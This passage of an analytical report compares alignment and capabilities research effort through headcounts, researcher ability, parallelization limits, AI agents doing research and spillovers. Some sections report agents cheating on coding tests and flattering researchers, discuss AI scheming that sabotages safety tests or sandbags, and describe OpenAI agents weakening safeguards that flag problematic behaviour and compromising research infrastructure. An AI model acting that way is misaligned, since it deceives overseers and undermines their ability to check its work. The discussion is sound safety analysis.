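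If very capable AI is 26 years away, the research is ready with a year to spare. If something shortens that to 24 years, all four chains are still a year from completion when the AI arrives, and neither hiring more people nor finishing all 900 person-years of divisible work early can make up the difference. Soares made this point against researchers who defend work that speeds up capabilities by arguing that it speeds up alignment more.

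Even in this model, headcount might matter at the field's present size. Soares thinks it more realistic that perhaps a tenth of the people would do the divisible work correctly, and only half the time. That work would then take twenty times as many people, or 720 for the full 25 years. The 2025 count was about 620 people in technical safety research.

The 25-year figure is invented, and the conclusion depends on it. Soares expects something that long because he thinks new fields tend to form around slightly wrong concepts, and only a later generation, trained on the partial results, can see past them. If alignment has to go through that three times, five years won't be enough however many people join. One reader who shared this view guessed that intellectually demanding fields take 30 to 40 years to mature, and could think of none that had matured faster. The history of physics and mathematics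 contains many examples that fit this view, but it is also where someone looking for such examples would go.

The strongest doubts concern whether alignment needs a deep theory. Soares thinks the search for the right concepts is serial, though he counts observing how current models behave as work that can be divided. His critics reply that practical methods might be enough to align systems a little more capable than today's, and that those systems could then help align the next ones. Another objection is that engineering has sped up enormously in wartime. Soares's side answers that large numbers of engineers can contribute once someone knows what to build, and that alignment hasn't reached that stage.

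### Whether alignment researchers "stack"

Soares has a related worry that people good enough to lead a line of research don't "stack", meaning that four times as many don't finish the job in a quarter of the time, because each new leader sets off in a new direction. Assistants and good support might double a leader's speed, but one leader hardly speeds up another, and Soares's own attempts to get several to work in the same direction had failed. In his extreme case, every direction would succeed after 30 years of work, so a hundred leaders would reach a solution no sooner than one.

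One reply is that most directions probably lead nowhere, and nobody can tell which until someone has tried them. Suppose one direction in a hundred would work and leaders choose independently. One leader has a 1% chance of picking a good direction, while the chance that at least one leader does is 18% with 20 leaders and 98% with 400. This is a strong reason to want more people, but they would make success more likely without making it come sooner, since the good direction still takes 30 years.

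More leaders also bring success sooner if some research directions take less time than others, because the field needs only one to succeed. Suppose that all the directions work, and that the time they take is spread evenly between 20 and 40 years. On average, one leader takes 30 years, the fastest of nine takes 22, and the fastest of 99 takes just over 20. Soares expects some gain of this kind, but a small one. The size of the gain depends on how much the times vary and how many people can lead. The person who replied thought that many more people could lead, but that they believed they had to fit into someone else's agenda to get paid.

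Another critic argued that no one should expect researchers to stack in the first place. If a thousand people can build a nuclear power plant, a million can't build it a thousand times faster, and one person working alone wouldn't simply take a thousand times as long. The critic added that large projects always need skilled management before extra people help at all, and that good researchers are not usually good managers. This seems correct. The poor stacking that Soares observed in alignment is still a reason to worry about deadlines, but it widens the gap with capabilities only if capability researchers stack better.

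### Which field runs into the limit first

*Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) argues that such limits apply to technological progress in general. More researchers help only if they can find different useful things to do at the same time and then combine the results. Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, imagines a robot factory that takes on unlimited numbers of engineers. Its productivity still wouldn't double in ten minutes, because the engineers would have to identify an improvement, install it and test it, probably several times.

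Trammell proposes that effective research input is either the actual input or the most that current tools allow people to use in parallel, whichever is smaller. Better tools raise this limit. A good simulator of the factory, for instance, would let engineers test many changes at once. Trammell thinks researchers have usually been scarcer than the tools to coordinate them, so the limit has seldom mattered. It could matter a great deal once AI systems do the research and their numbers grow very quickly. If the limit rises as fast as the research input, the standard growth models still hold. If it rises much more slowly, automation might make progress faster without making it accelerate indefinitely.

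A limit on how many people a field can use at once can distort a headcount ratio in either direction. Suppose there are 100 alignment researchers and 2,000 capabilities researchers, a ratio of 1 to 20. If capabilities can use only 1,000 people at once, the effective ratio is 1 to 10. If capabilities can use everyone but alignment can use only 50 people, the effective ratio is 1 to 40.

Judging by size alone, capabilities research is nearer its ceiling than alignment research. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes how a growing population of researchers shares out the most divisible tasks first, leaving new arrivals with tasks that are harder to split. Capabilities has many times the staff of alignment, so it should have used up more of the easily divided tasks. It also depends more on long training runs, and Trammell points out that more chips allow more runs side by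 side but can't shorten the sequence of calculations within one. Only faster chips or other technical advances can do that.

On the other hand, capability work may be unusually easy to divide. Thousands of people can each try a small change to a shared system and keep whatever raises an agreed score. If the remaining progress comes mostly from scaling up known methods, as some researchers expect, few long sequences of steps that must be done in order may remain. Alignment has no agreed score for its hardest problems, and some of its work may have to wait until very capable systems exist to study, when the least time remains.

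I read these arguments as indirect evidence that the ceiling differs more within alignment than between the two fields. Testing today's models could probably absorb many more people, while theoretical work may have reached its ceiling with a few dozen, if Soares is right. Trammell suggests measuring such ceilings by giving larger and larger groups of AI agents a well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and seeing when extra agents stop helping. Researchers could do the same with alignment problems, but only where a computer can score the answers, and those problems are probably the easiest to divide up anyway.

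## Researcher ability and the number of researchers

A headcount also treats every researcher as equally productive. To drop that assumption, we can multiply the number of researchers, L, by their average ability, q:

effective input = L × q

Ability here means how much a person would get done in a year with a given amount of compute and support. It covers talent, training and experience, which are hard to tell apart. If alignment researchers were on average twice as able as capability researchers, a headcount ratio of 1 to 20 would be an effective ratio of 1 to 10.

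Average ability can change as a field grows. Suppose a field has 100 researchers with an ability of 1 and gains 100 more with an ability of 0.5. Its headcount doubles, but its effective input rises by only 50%. Someone who looked only at the headcount would see output per person fall by a quarter and might conclude that the subject had become harder.

### How much of the fall in productivity is a fall in ability

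In *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, Ekerdt and Wu (2026) estimate that the average ability of American researchers fell by 52.6% between 1960 and 2021. In their model, the distribution of ability in the population stays the same, but research draws in less able people as it expands.

Workers in the model differ in three ways: a general skill that benefits them only if they have a degree, an ability for research, and an ability for other graduate jobs. They go to college if they expect to gain from it. Graduates then choose between research and other work based on pay and how much they like each job. When few people go to college, those who go have a lot of the general skill. As more people go, each additional graduate or researcher has less of it than the average one.

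According to the 2024 version of Ekerdt and Wu's study, the share of American workers with degrees rose from about 10% in 1960 to 37% in 2017, and the share working as researchers rose from 0.6% to 1.4%. They counted as researchers the scientists and engineers who told a national survey of graduates that their main activity was research or development, and used census data to extend the series back to 1960.

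Nobody can observe ability directly, so Ekerdt and Wu inferred it from earnings. Pay became more unequal among both researchers and other graduates, as the model predicts if both groups took in less able people. They also followed people who changed jobs between 2010 and 2015 and found that, after adjusting for sex and ethnicity, those about to leave research earned about 5% less than the researchers who stayed. If people who switch jobs were nearly indifferent between research and other work, the marginal researcher is less able than the average one.

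Nearly all of the estimated fall comes from the growth of college education. The share of graduates who go into research shrank, which slightly raised the average.

This changes the estimate of β, the exponent for rising difficulty. With λ at 1 and knowledge growing steadily, we can estimate it as:

β = (growth in the number of researchers − annual fall in their ability) / growth in knowledge

In an example from the 2024 version, the number of researchers grows by 2.6% a year and knowledge by 1.5%, which gives a β of about 1.7 before accounting for ability. Ability had fallen by 48.9% by 2017, or about 1.2% a year, and subtracting this decline from the growth in researchers lowers β to about 0.9. Ekerdt and Wu report the same change as a rise in φ, which is 1 − β, from −0.72 to 0.07. If the population grows by 1% a year, the lower β raises the economy's predicted long-run growth from 0.58%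 to 1.08%.

Part of the fall in research productivity that Bloom and colleagues documented may be temporary. In this model, average ability falls only while researchers are becoming a larger share of the workforce. It levels off once that share stops growing, even if the number of researchers keeps growing with the population. The duplication that λ describes, by contrast, gets worse as the number of researchers grows. An estimate of λ from headcounts could still include some of the effect of falling ability, so adjusting separately for ability could count that effect twice.

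The weakest step is attributing the whole rise in pay inequality to selection. Inequality could have risen for many other reasons, and it also rose somewhat among workers without degrees. Based on Ekerdt and Wu's sensitivity figures, if the rise in inequality due to selection were a tenth smaller in both groups of graduates, the estimated fall in ability would be roughly 15% smaller.

Other evidence supports the same conclusion. Scientists and engineers in a cohort first surveyed in 1997 had lower and more varied test scores than those in a 1979 cohort, while other workers' scores showed no such change. Inventors who received their first patent in the 2010s got about 40% fewer citations per year of patenting than those who started in the 1980s, after adjusting for the year, the technology and the number of co-inventors. Ekerdt and Wu warn that differences in experience could explain part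 of this. They also cite a Danish study in which the average IQ of new PhD students fell substantially as PhD places expanded. I find the direction of the effect convincing, but I am much less certain about the figure of one half.

### How unequal researchers are

Average ability matters more when comparing fields if researchers differ a lot in ability, and citations suggest that they do. Frahm and Shepelyansky (2026), in *Gini coefficient of scientists and universities*, found that the most cited 10% of scientists at Princeton had 69% of the university's citations, while the bottom half had under 3%. Across the eight universities they examined, the top tenth's share ranged from 53% to 69%.

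These figures probably exaggerate the differences in ability, because older scientists have had more time to accumulate citations. Frahm and Shepelyansky left out scientists with fewer than 500 citations, many of them students and recent graduates, and subtracted 500 from everyone else's total. At Princeton, citations looked less unequal after these steps than they did with nearly everyone included. Simple paper counts can understate the differences in ability, because they ignore the quality of the papers. According to *Top performers and top journals* (2026), the most productive scientists' advantage is small in lower-ranked journals and clear in the highest-ranked ones.

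Bertolotti, Myers and Tham (2025), in *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science*, tried to measure productivity without counting papers or citations. They used a survey that asked professors at about 150 American institutions how much salary they would give up for more research funding or fewer administrative duties. Someone who expects to produce a lot of knowledge with extra funding should be willing to give up more salary for it. The median professor would give up 10 cents for a dollar of funding and $68 for one less hour of administrative work.

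They used these answers, along with the funding and time each professor already had, to estimate how much knowledge each one expected to produce from the same inputs. Within broad fields, a researcher at the 90th percentile was about 52 times as productive as one at the 10th. In narrower fields, with more adjustments, the ratio was about 29. Differences in productivity accounted for roughly half of the variation in output between researchers.

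Bertolotti and colleagues regard these numbers as plausible upper bounds. The professors answered hypothetical questions, and the method measures their beliefs about their own productivity, which may be wrong. Any resource the survey missed, such as a good laboratory, would look like personal productivity. The survey also could not separate lasting ability from advantages built up over a career.

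They also compared the total output of whole fields, which is close to what people do with a research ratio. The biggest source of the differences was how well each field matched funding and time to its most productive people, ahead of the number of researchers, their productivity and total resources. By their estimate, allocating existing resources better would raise total scientific output by about 160%. Even if the true gain is much smaller, two fields with the same staff and budget could produce quite different amounts.

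### The same headcount with different people

To see how this could affect a ratio, suppose that an exceptional researcher produces as much as 17 ordinary ones, and that one researcher in ten is exceptional. The top tenth then produces about 65% of the results, similar to the citation shares at Princeton and Cambridge. Capabilities has 2,000 researchers, 200 of them exceptional, so its effective input is 200 × 17 + 1,800, or 5,200. Alignment has 100 researchers. The table shows alignment's position for different numbers of exceptional researchers. The last column assumes that λ is 0.5 and everything else is equal.

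| Exceptional people among alignment's 100 | Effective input ratio | Alignment's speed relative to capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 52 | 14% |
| 2 | 1 to 39 | 16% |
| 10 | 1 to 20 | 22% |
| 30 | 1 to 9 | 33% |
| 100 | 1 to 3 | 57% |

In the middle row, the effective ratio equals the headcount ratio. If both fields have the same mix of researchers, differences in ability don't change the comparison, however large they are. But these differences make the comparison sensitive to which field the exceptional researchers join.

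It also makes luck matter more in a small field. If alignment drew its 100 people at random from the same pool, it would get between 5 and 15 exceptional researchers about 94% of the time. The effective ratio could then be anywhere between 1:29 and 1:15, even if neither field were better at recruiting.

### Who goes into alignment

One reason to expect high ability in alignment is that its first researchers joined when the field offered few jobs and little prestige. They must have cared about the problem or believed they were well suited to it. In Ekerdt and Wu's model, such people enter first, and average ability falls as others follow. But people who care about a problem aren't necessarily good at solving it, so a field that selects for concern could end up with researchers of ordinary ability.

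Growth could also raise average ability. In the job-change data, graduates who were about to move into research earned about 13% more than those who stayed in other work, so the people at the margin of a field can be better than its average member. If alignment became better paid and more respected, it might attract able people who now stay away. It could also recruit from new places. When Ekerdt and Wu allowed immigrants to differ from other researchers in ability, the estimated fall in average ability since 1970 shrank from 37.6% to 31.7%, though they thought the implied differences were implausibly large.

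How quickly average ability falls as the field grows depends on how many people could do the work. The roughly 620 technical safety staff counted in 2025 would be a large part of a pool of 2,000 but a negligible part of a pool of a million programmers. People who think alignment needs rare conceptual talent assume the smaller pool, though the larger one seems more accurate for routine testing of models.

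Alignment is probably at a disadvantage in hiring the best researchers, because companies can earn money from capabilities research and so have a reason to outbid nonprofits and universities. Losing a few of these researchers could have a large effect. If all ten exceptional alignment researchers in the example moved to capabilities, the headcount ratio would go from 1:20 to about 1:22, while the effective ratio would go to 1:60.

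The same arithmetic gives a more favourable result for training programmes. Suppose a programme has 100 graduates, ten of them exceptional, and half go into each field. Even if all ten exceptional graduates chose capabilities, the effective ratio would improve from 1 to 20 to about 1 to 17, because alignment is so much smaller. The programme would still add more than four times as much to capabilities as to alignment, so the improved ratio doesn't show that it is worthwhile.

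Another common worry is a shortage of mentors and of people who can lead a line of research. New researchers without guidance may spend years on unpromising questions, and experienced ones who supervise them have less time for their own work. Some indirect evidence suggests that training matters. *Will The University Endowment Tax Slow Scientific Progress?* (Angrist, Diederichs and Ellison, 2026) found that graduates of the top eight American economics PhD programmes produced 60–75% more publications, weighted by impact, than comparable graduates of other American programmes. Connections to journal editors and the influence of fellow students didn't appear to explain the gap.

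But fast growth strains mentoring in any field. If safety staff grows by 21% a year and nobody leaves, about 44% of the staff will have joined within the past three years. For capabilities, where the rougher estimate is 30–40% growth a year, the share is 55–64%, so capabilities would have proportionally more newcomers to train. Mentoring would be a bigger problem for alignment only if it had fewer capable mentors to begin with, or if its newcomers needed more guidance because the field has fewer settled methods.

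Most of these claims are opinion. Those about motivation, the size of the talent pool and the supply of mentors rest on people's impressions of the field, as does the earlier complaint that growth brought in many researchers but few new agendas. The data on earnings, citations and funding cover American workers and academic scientists, and none of them compare alignment staff with capability staff. If potential leaders are joining other people's agendas to get paid, as one of Soares's critics believed, the way funders choose projects causes some of the apparent shortage of leaders.

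A good way to get some evidence would be to apply Ekerdt and Wu's comparison of leavers and stayers to people who move between alignment and capabilities, comparing their pay or earlier results with those of colleagues who stayed. If the people leaving alignment were better than those who remained, the headcount would not show the drop in average ability. Pay would be misleading for anyone who had accepted a lower salary to work on alignment.

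### Whether quality makes numbers irrelevant

In the table, even if every alignment researcher were exceptional, capabilities would still have three times the effective input, because it has exceptional researchers too. To match it, alignment's 100 researchers would have to be 20 times as able as the average capability researcher. This is one reason to doubt the stronger claim, which some people make, that only the best researchers matter and headcounts are therefore almost uninformative.

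Even able researchers' output depends on their colleagues. Chandra and Xu (2025), in *Where Discovery Happens*, compared life scientists' output before and after they moved between institutions. They attributed 50–60% of a scientist's output to the institution, and two thirds of that effect to the presence of star researchers. In a later version, they add that scientists who leave a strong institution don't keep its advantages. A star therefore contributes more where they have more colleagues to influence, and may produce less after a company hires them away.

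How much a top researcher needs a team depends on the work. Someone with ideas for ten experiments on a large model, but only enough engineers to run two, will gain little from being more able. A theorist working on a proof may benefit much less from assistants. The number of researchers should therefore matter more in experimental alignment research than in theory.

Suppose, though, that progress depends on the single best person in each field. Larger fields still have an advantage, because they are more likely to contain someone extraordinary. The size of this advantage depends on how productivity is distributed. *Causal asymmetry suggests productivity underlies scientific collaboration* (2026) reports that counts of researchers' publications best fit a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of productivity follows a bell curve. If the 90th-to-10th percentile ratio is 29, as in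 the survey of professors, the best of 100 people would typically be about 25 times as productive as the median researcher, and the best of 2,000 about 86 times.

On these assumptions, a headcount ratio of 1 to 20 between alignment and capabilities becomes a ratio of about 1 to 3.4 between the best people in each field. There is only a 1 in 21 chance that the most able person works on alignment. Bertolotti and colleagues found that productivity among the most productive researchers follows a power law, which has more extreme values at the top than a lognormal distribution. A power law would probably give the larger field a bigger advantage.

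A small field could do better than this if it could recognise exceptional people before hiring them. The survey of professors suggests that this is difficult, since Bertolotti and colleagues found that the gap between the resources researchers had and those they should have had was hard to predict. If one candidate in ten is exceptional and nobody can tell which, a field that hires ten people has a 35% chance of hiring no exceptional researchers. With 50 hires, the chance is about 0.5%.

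## AI systems as researchers in both fields

Two fields with the same headcount can do different amounts of research because of differences in ability or because of AI agents. An agent is a model that works through a task by itself, for example by writing code, running it and fixing the errors. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's research organisation was using 3.1 agent workdays for every workday of human labour by mid-August 2026. For October, The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives an average of 5.7 agent workdays a day for each researcher. A headcount leaves out this work, though an agent's workday may be worth much less than a person's.

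### How AI labour changes the ratio

Let H be a field's human research input, and suppose that AI multiplies its effective input by m. The effective input is then m × H, and dividing alignment by capabilities gives:

effective ratio = (H_a / H_c) × (m_a / m_c)

AI changes the ratio between the two fields only if it multiplies productivity more in one than in the other. If it makes both ten times as productive, the ratio stays the same, but capabilities reaches any dangerous level sooner.

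Suppose there are 100 alignment researchers and 2,000 capability researchers. If AI multiplies effective input by 2 in alignment and by 5 in capabilities, the ratio goes from 1:20 to 1:50. With λ at 0.5 and everything else equal, alignment's speed relative to capabilities falls from 22% to 14%. If the multipliers are swapped, the ratio improves to 1:8 and alignment's relative speed rises to 35%.

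The multipliers depend partly on where companies choose to use their agents. Suppose AI adds labour equivalent to 10,000 researchers, and a quarter of it goes to alignment. Alignment then has the equivalent of 2,600 researchers and capabilities has 9,500, a ratio of about 1 to 3.7. Here m_a is 26 and m_c is just under 5, because a given amount of extra labour is a bigger multiple of a small field. As AI takes over more of the work, the effective ratio depends less on the number of people in each field and approaches the ratio in which companies divide the AI labour. A company can change that division quickly, since moving an agent to another field mostly means giving it different instructions.

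### What AI does in research now

OpenAI estimates how often its agents finish tasks delegated by researchers without further human help. The estimated rate rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's caution that researchers may have changed what they delegate, so better agents may not account for the whole rise.

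Success also depends on the type of task. Between 1 August and 18 October, the success rate was 79% for watching training runs for problems and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users. Given this roughly threefold difference between two kinds of engineering work, a single success rate can't represent a whole field.

In October, the median OpenAI researcher used agents worth $2,400 a day at the prices outside customers pay, up from just over $600 in mid-August. Emberson describes the same trend in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. Some of the increase may come from a switch to more expensive models. Over 250 working days, $2,400 a day is $600,000. Giving that much to each of the roughly 620 people in the 2025 count of technical safety staff would cost about $370 million a year. Alignment researchers at nonprofits and universities could therefore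 have a low m_a because they can't afford as many agents.

A survey of 101 people at OpenAI gives a rough idea of the multiplier. The median respondent would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. If the team would get the same amount done either way, agents make each remaining person about 1.7 times as productive.

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, gets a higher figure for Anthropic, where the amount of code each contributor merged per day had risen eightfold by the second quarter of 2026. In Kwa's basic model, researchers used to spend half their time coding, and AI helps only with that half. Research output per person then rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. Kwa settles on about 2.5 because some of the extra code is probably verbose or barely useful, and notes that others at METR disagree.

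The same model shows why the multiplier could differ between fields. If a theorist spends 20% of their time coding, an eightfold increase in code multiplies their output by only 8^0.2, or about 1.5. These are gains in output per person, and effective input rises by less because the supply of compute doesn't grow with them.

OpenAI could estimate m_a/m_c, at least for staff, by publishing separate survey answers for safety and capability teams. If capability teams would give up 40% of their headcount and safety teams only 25%, the staff multipliers would be about 1.7 and 1.3, and a safety-to-capability ratio of 1 to 20 would become 1 to 25. Without this breakdown, changes in human effort are hard to interpret. OpenAI's count of workweeks spent on safety and alignment rose 77% between January and September, the largest absolute rise of any research area it tracked. If agents helped capability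 staff more than safety staff over those months, the effective ratio improved less than the count suggests.

Anthropic estimated that AI-driven work used about 12% of its AI research and development compute in the week of 13 to 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). The ratio of 1 to 7 quoted earlier for AI-driven work treated this 12% as safety's share of that work, so the estimate doesn't support it.

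An index weighted by human working time gives a larger share, with Anthropic's model Claude leading 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude counts as leading a task when it completes most of it from a broad prompt under human supervision. Some of the ratings behind the index come from Claude itself. Both estimates could be right if Claude tends to lead work that needs few chips, such as coding. Neither estimate separates alignment from capabilities research, so they can't show which field gains more.

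Agents are weaker at deciding what to do. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that people had stepped in at least once in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully over the previous six months. High-level planning was still a minimal part of agents' output. OpenAI researchers complained about agents' judgement, but they also credited Codex, the company's coding agent, with helping to produce key ideas for training GPT-6.2 Astra.

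Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test of this kind of judgement. Anthropic took 129 research sessions in which a person went in an unhelpful direction, showed Claude the work up to that point and asked for the next step. A second copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whose choice was better. The best model of November 2025 beat the person 51% of the time, and the best model of April 2026 did so 64% of the time. Because Anthropic chose moments when people had done badly, the test shows that Claude improved, but not that it has better judgement than researchers in general.

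All this evidence concerns either AI research as a whole or capability work. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) warn that existing data, which come mostly from capability benchmarks, may not show whether automation speeds up capabilities more than safety. For now, estimates of m_a/m_c have to be based on arguments about what each kind of research involves.

### Why capabilities might speed up first

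One forecaster tried to compare the two fields systematically and concluded that most areas of capability research will get a tenfold speed-up before safety research does. For five areas in each field, the forecaster combined their own ratings with those of several AI models on seven factors that affect how easily AI could speed up the work. In the table, 10 is the most favourable score for automation, and the group averages come from the forecaster's ratings.

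| Factor | Weight | Safety average | Capabilities average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, quick feedback | 2.5 | 3.4 | 7.5 |
| Limited more by labour than by compute | 2.5 | 8.1 | 4.5 |
| Engineering rather than new insight | 1.5 | 4.9 | 7.1 |
| Short tasks | 1.0 | 5.5 | 5.6 |
| Companies' incentive to automate | 0.5 | 4.0 | 9.1 |
| Low risk from AI sabotage | 0.4 | 1.2 | 8.6 |
| Plentiful data | 0.2 | 3.3 | 6.8 |
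| Weighted total | | 5.21 | 6.45 |

Feedback accounts for most of the gap in the totals. A capability researcher can often see within hours whether a change made a model more accurate or cheaper to run, and can train AI systems directly on that result. If safety research had feedback as good as capability research has, the gap would shrink from 1.24 points to 0.06.

Compute is the main factor in safety's favour, because extra labour helps less where chips are the bottleneck. If agents made staff ten times as fast in both fields, effective input to capabilities would rise about 3.5 times, given a labour exponent of 0.55. If alignment's exponent were 0.8, its effective input would rise about 6.3 times, and an alignment-to-capabilities ratio of 1 to 20 would improve to about 1 to 11. Doubling this factor's weight in the forecast would cut the gap to 0.14 points, so the conclusion depends heavily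 on two weights that the forecaster chose by judgement.

The forecaster spent about a week on the work, describes the model as highly uncertain and asks readers not to put much weight on the conclusions. The model leaves out how well work divides among many agents and where people remain a bottleneck. Progress in AI might also speed up every area at nearly the same time, in which case the order in which they speed up would matter much less.

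The averages also have exceptions. Improving algorithms for pre-training, the long first stage of training on text, scored below three of the five safety areas because it needs so much compute. Alignment theory scored lowest of the ten areas.

The scores predict an order, but not the size of m_a/m_c or how long alignment would lag. In one of the forecaster's scenarios, capabilities gets a tenfold speed-up in 2030 and alignment in 2032. In those two years, capabilities would make twenty years of progress at today's pace, while alignment might make little more than two. A tenfold speed-up also requires a large increase in effective input, a hundredfold if λ is 0.5.

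A commenter objected that capability research may lose its advantage in feedback. Once AI systems do well on most tasks that take a week, testing a new system on tasks of that length also takes a week, while researchers could still study many alignment questions with short experiments. Some capability work would avoid this delay. For example, people who make training cheaper don't need to measure new abilities, and pre-training researchers can use a model's accuracy at predicting text as a quick substitute for long tests.

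Another commenter suggested that some research benefits from large amounts of mediocre work. Researchers who design safeguards against hostile models can learn from thousands of simulated attacks, even if those attacks would fool only an amateur. Agents would therefore raise m_a for this part of safety research before they could match the field's best people.

The forecaster proposes several remedies and is most excited about safety researchers and engineers building tools that automate their own field's work. The forecaster also suggests improving the feedback by building benchmarks and deliberately misaligned test models, which would make more safety problems measurable. Another proposal is to let safety researchers use each new model for a month before capability researchers get it. This would help even if m_a stayed below m_c, but each head start would speed up safety work for only one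 month.

### What people can check

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith also thinks that automation depends largely on whether people can tell good research from bad, but he doesn't think this puts all of alignment at a disadvantage. He distinguishes three ways of evaluating research. People can give some work a clear numerical score. In ordinary science, they run experiments but still have to interpret the results. In conceptual research, they can only think about an argument and debate it.

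Much alignment research is experimental, such as testing when models deceive people or studying what happens inside them. Carlsmith expects this work to be about as hard to automate as physics, biology, or some parts of capability research, where people also have to choose experiments and interpret the results. The experiments may sometimes require a lot of compute, for example if researchers have to compare many ways of pre-training a model.

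Poor evaluation also holds back capability research. Agents cheat on coding tests and tell researchers what they want to hear in both fields, so companies have strong commercial reasons to find solutions, which alignment researchers could also use. Carlsmith finds this only partly reassuring, because the solutions might arrive when capability research is already accelerating and little time remains.

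He is more worried about conceptual alignment research, which includes working out how a future system could become dangerous and judging whether an overall safety plan makes sense. People have a poor record of settling such questions, as long-running disputes in philosophy and politics show. If human experts can't agree on which alignment work is good, they will struggle to train AI systems to produce it.

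A simple calculation shows how slow checking could hold alignment back. Suppose agents make everything except checking ten times as fast. If checking used to take 10% of researchers' time, the field as a whole becomes about 5.3 times as fast. If it used to take 40%, the field becomes only about 2.2 times as fast. If the first case describes capabilities and the second describes alignment, a ratio of 1 to 20 becomes about 1 to 48. Even infinitely fast agents would speed up the fields by only 10 and 2.5 times, and the ratio would be 1 to 80. (All these percentages are invented.)

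Carlsmith proposes automating experimental alignment research first. His initial goal is an AI that can safely do alignment research as well as the best human experts, and he is cautiously optimistic that reaching it won't take major conceptual advances that nobody can test. Large numbers of automated researchers could then test ways of checking conceptual work, such as having AI systems debate each other before a human judge or examining a model's internal workings for signs of dishonesty. People who think alignment still lacks its basic concepts have reason to doubt this plan, because it would speed up experiments before the conceptual work they consider most important.

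### An experiment in automated alignment research

In April 2026, Anthropic published a demonstration of agents carrying out an alignment project on their own. The agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, which will matter if people have to oversee systems more capable than themselves. Each method's score was the share it closed of the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers.

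The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that nine AI agents worked in parallel and shared their findings in a common forum. They proposed the hypotheses and designed every experiment. The agents closed 97% of the gap in 800 hours of combined working time, using about $18,000 of compute. Two human researchers closed about 23% of it in about a week.

Two people working full time for a week put in about 80 hours, so the agents had roughly ten times as much working time and closed about four times as much of the gap. The last part of the gap may have been much harder to close than the first, so these figures don't show that people were more productive per hour. Nine agents working around the clock could put in 800 hours in less than four days, and adding more agents would be far easier than hiring more researchers.

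The result is good evidence that AI can speed up alignment research when progress on the problem can be scored. It is much weaker evidence about the rest of the field, because people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The agents' result also didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells, and a better score helps alignment less if the improvement disappears on the systems people need to supervise.

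Agents have also done very well on capability problems that have a score. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up a program that trains a small AI system. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. The two experiments are too different to give a value for m_a/m_c, but they fit Carlsmith's view that being able to check the work matters more than its field.

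### AI researchers that people can't trust

So far, the agents have been trying to do what people asked, even if they sometimes did it badly. Carlsmith treats scheming, in which an AI secretly pursues power for its own ends, as a separate problem. Such an AI might sabotage its research or deliberately underperform.

Sabotage by AI agents would probably damage alignment more than capabilities. A sabotaged capability experiment usually produces a worse model, which people can notice, while a sabotaged safety test could produce a convincing report that a dangerous model is safe. Such work would lower m_a, possibly below 1, however many results the agents produced.

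A commenter on the tenfold forecast pointed out that AI systems with human-level abilities may well not scheme, and suggested considering both a scenario in which alignment keeps pace and one in which capabilities speeds up first. The forecaster agreed that a better model would do this, but said that removing the risk of sabotage wouldn't change the overall conclusion. In their scoring, it would reduce capabilities' lead from 1.24 points to about 0.94.

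In October 2026, OpenAI reported that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. Whatever the cause, people who use agents for safety research now have to spend time checking for this kind of interference.

Untrustworthy agents can slow capability research too. In July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks. But capability researchers can often turn to other work. When OpenAI placed further restrictions on its Astra model in August, the computing power going to that class of model fell by 59% in a week in the training workloads OpenAI analysed. Increased use by other models offset about 85% of the drop.

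## Work that advances both fields, and how it is counted

This report has so far counted each researcher, chip and agent toward only one field, but a lot of work helps both. A method that makes a model follow instructions also makes the model easier to sell, and a more capable model gives alignment researchers something new to study. Input ratios don't count these spillovers, which are progress in one field that comes from work done for the other.

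### Adding spillovers to the formula

Suppose that a fraction s_a of capability research is as useful to alignment as alignment research itself, and that a fraction s_c of alignment research is equally useful to capabilities. Each field's effective input is then its own input plus a share of the other's:

effective input for alignment = L_a + s_a × L_c

effective input for capabilities = L_c + s_c × L_a

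With 100 alignment researchers, 2,000 capability researchers and both fractions at 5%, alignment gains the equivalent of 100 researchers and capabilities gains the equivalent of 5. Alignment's effective input is then 200, twice the headcount, and the ratio of alignment to capabilities input rises from 1:20 to about 1:10. If λ is 0.5 and everything else is equal, alignment moves at 32% of the speed of capabilities, up from 22%.

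A small fraction of capabilities research has this much effect because the field is so large. Even if 50% of alignment research also advanced capabilities, it would add only 2.5% to capabilities. Nobody seems to have measured either fraction, and the effective ratio depends heavily on s_a. If s_a is 1%, the ratio is about 1:17, and if it is 20%, the ratio is 1:4. The fraction probably also varies within alignment. People who test current models may benefit from capabilities research every week, while theorists may get almost nothing from it.

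Spillovers also change how much extra staff add. With a 5% spillover, doubling the number of alignment researchers raises the field's effective input by only 50%, because the half that comes from capabilities stays the same. Halving the number of capability researchers would reduce alignment's effective input by a quarter, but the ratio of alignment to capabilities input would still improve from 1:10 to about 1:7.

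### Learning from human feedback

The best-known spillover from alignment to capabilities is learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers from a model, a second model learns to predict which answer they would prefer, and developers train the first model to give answers that the second scores highly. Alignment researchers, including Paul Christiano, developed the method because nobody can write down a formula for everything people want from an AI system.

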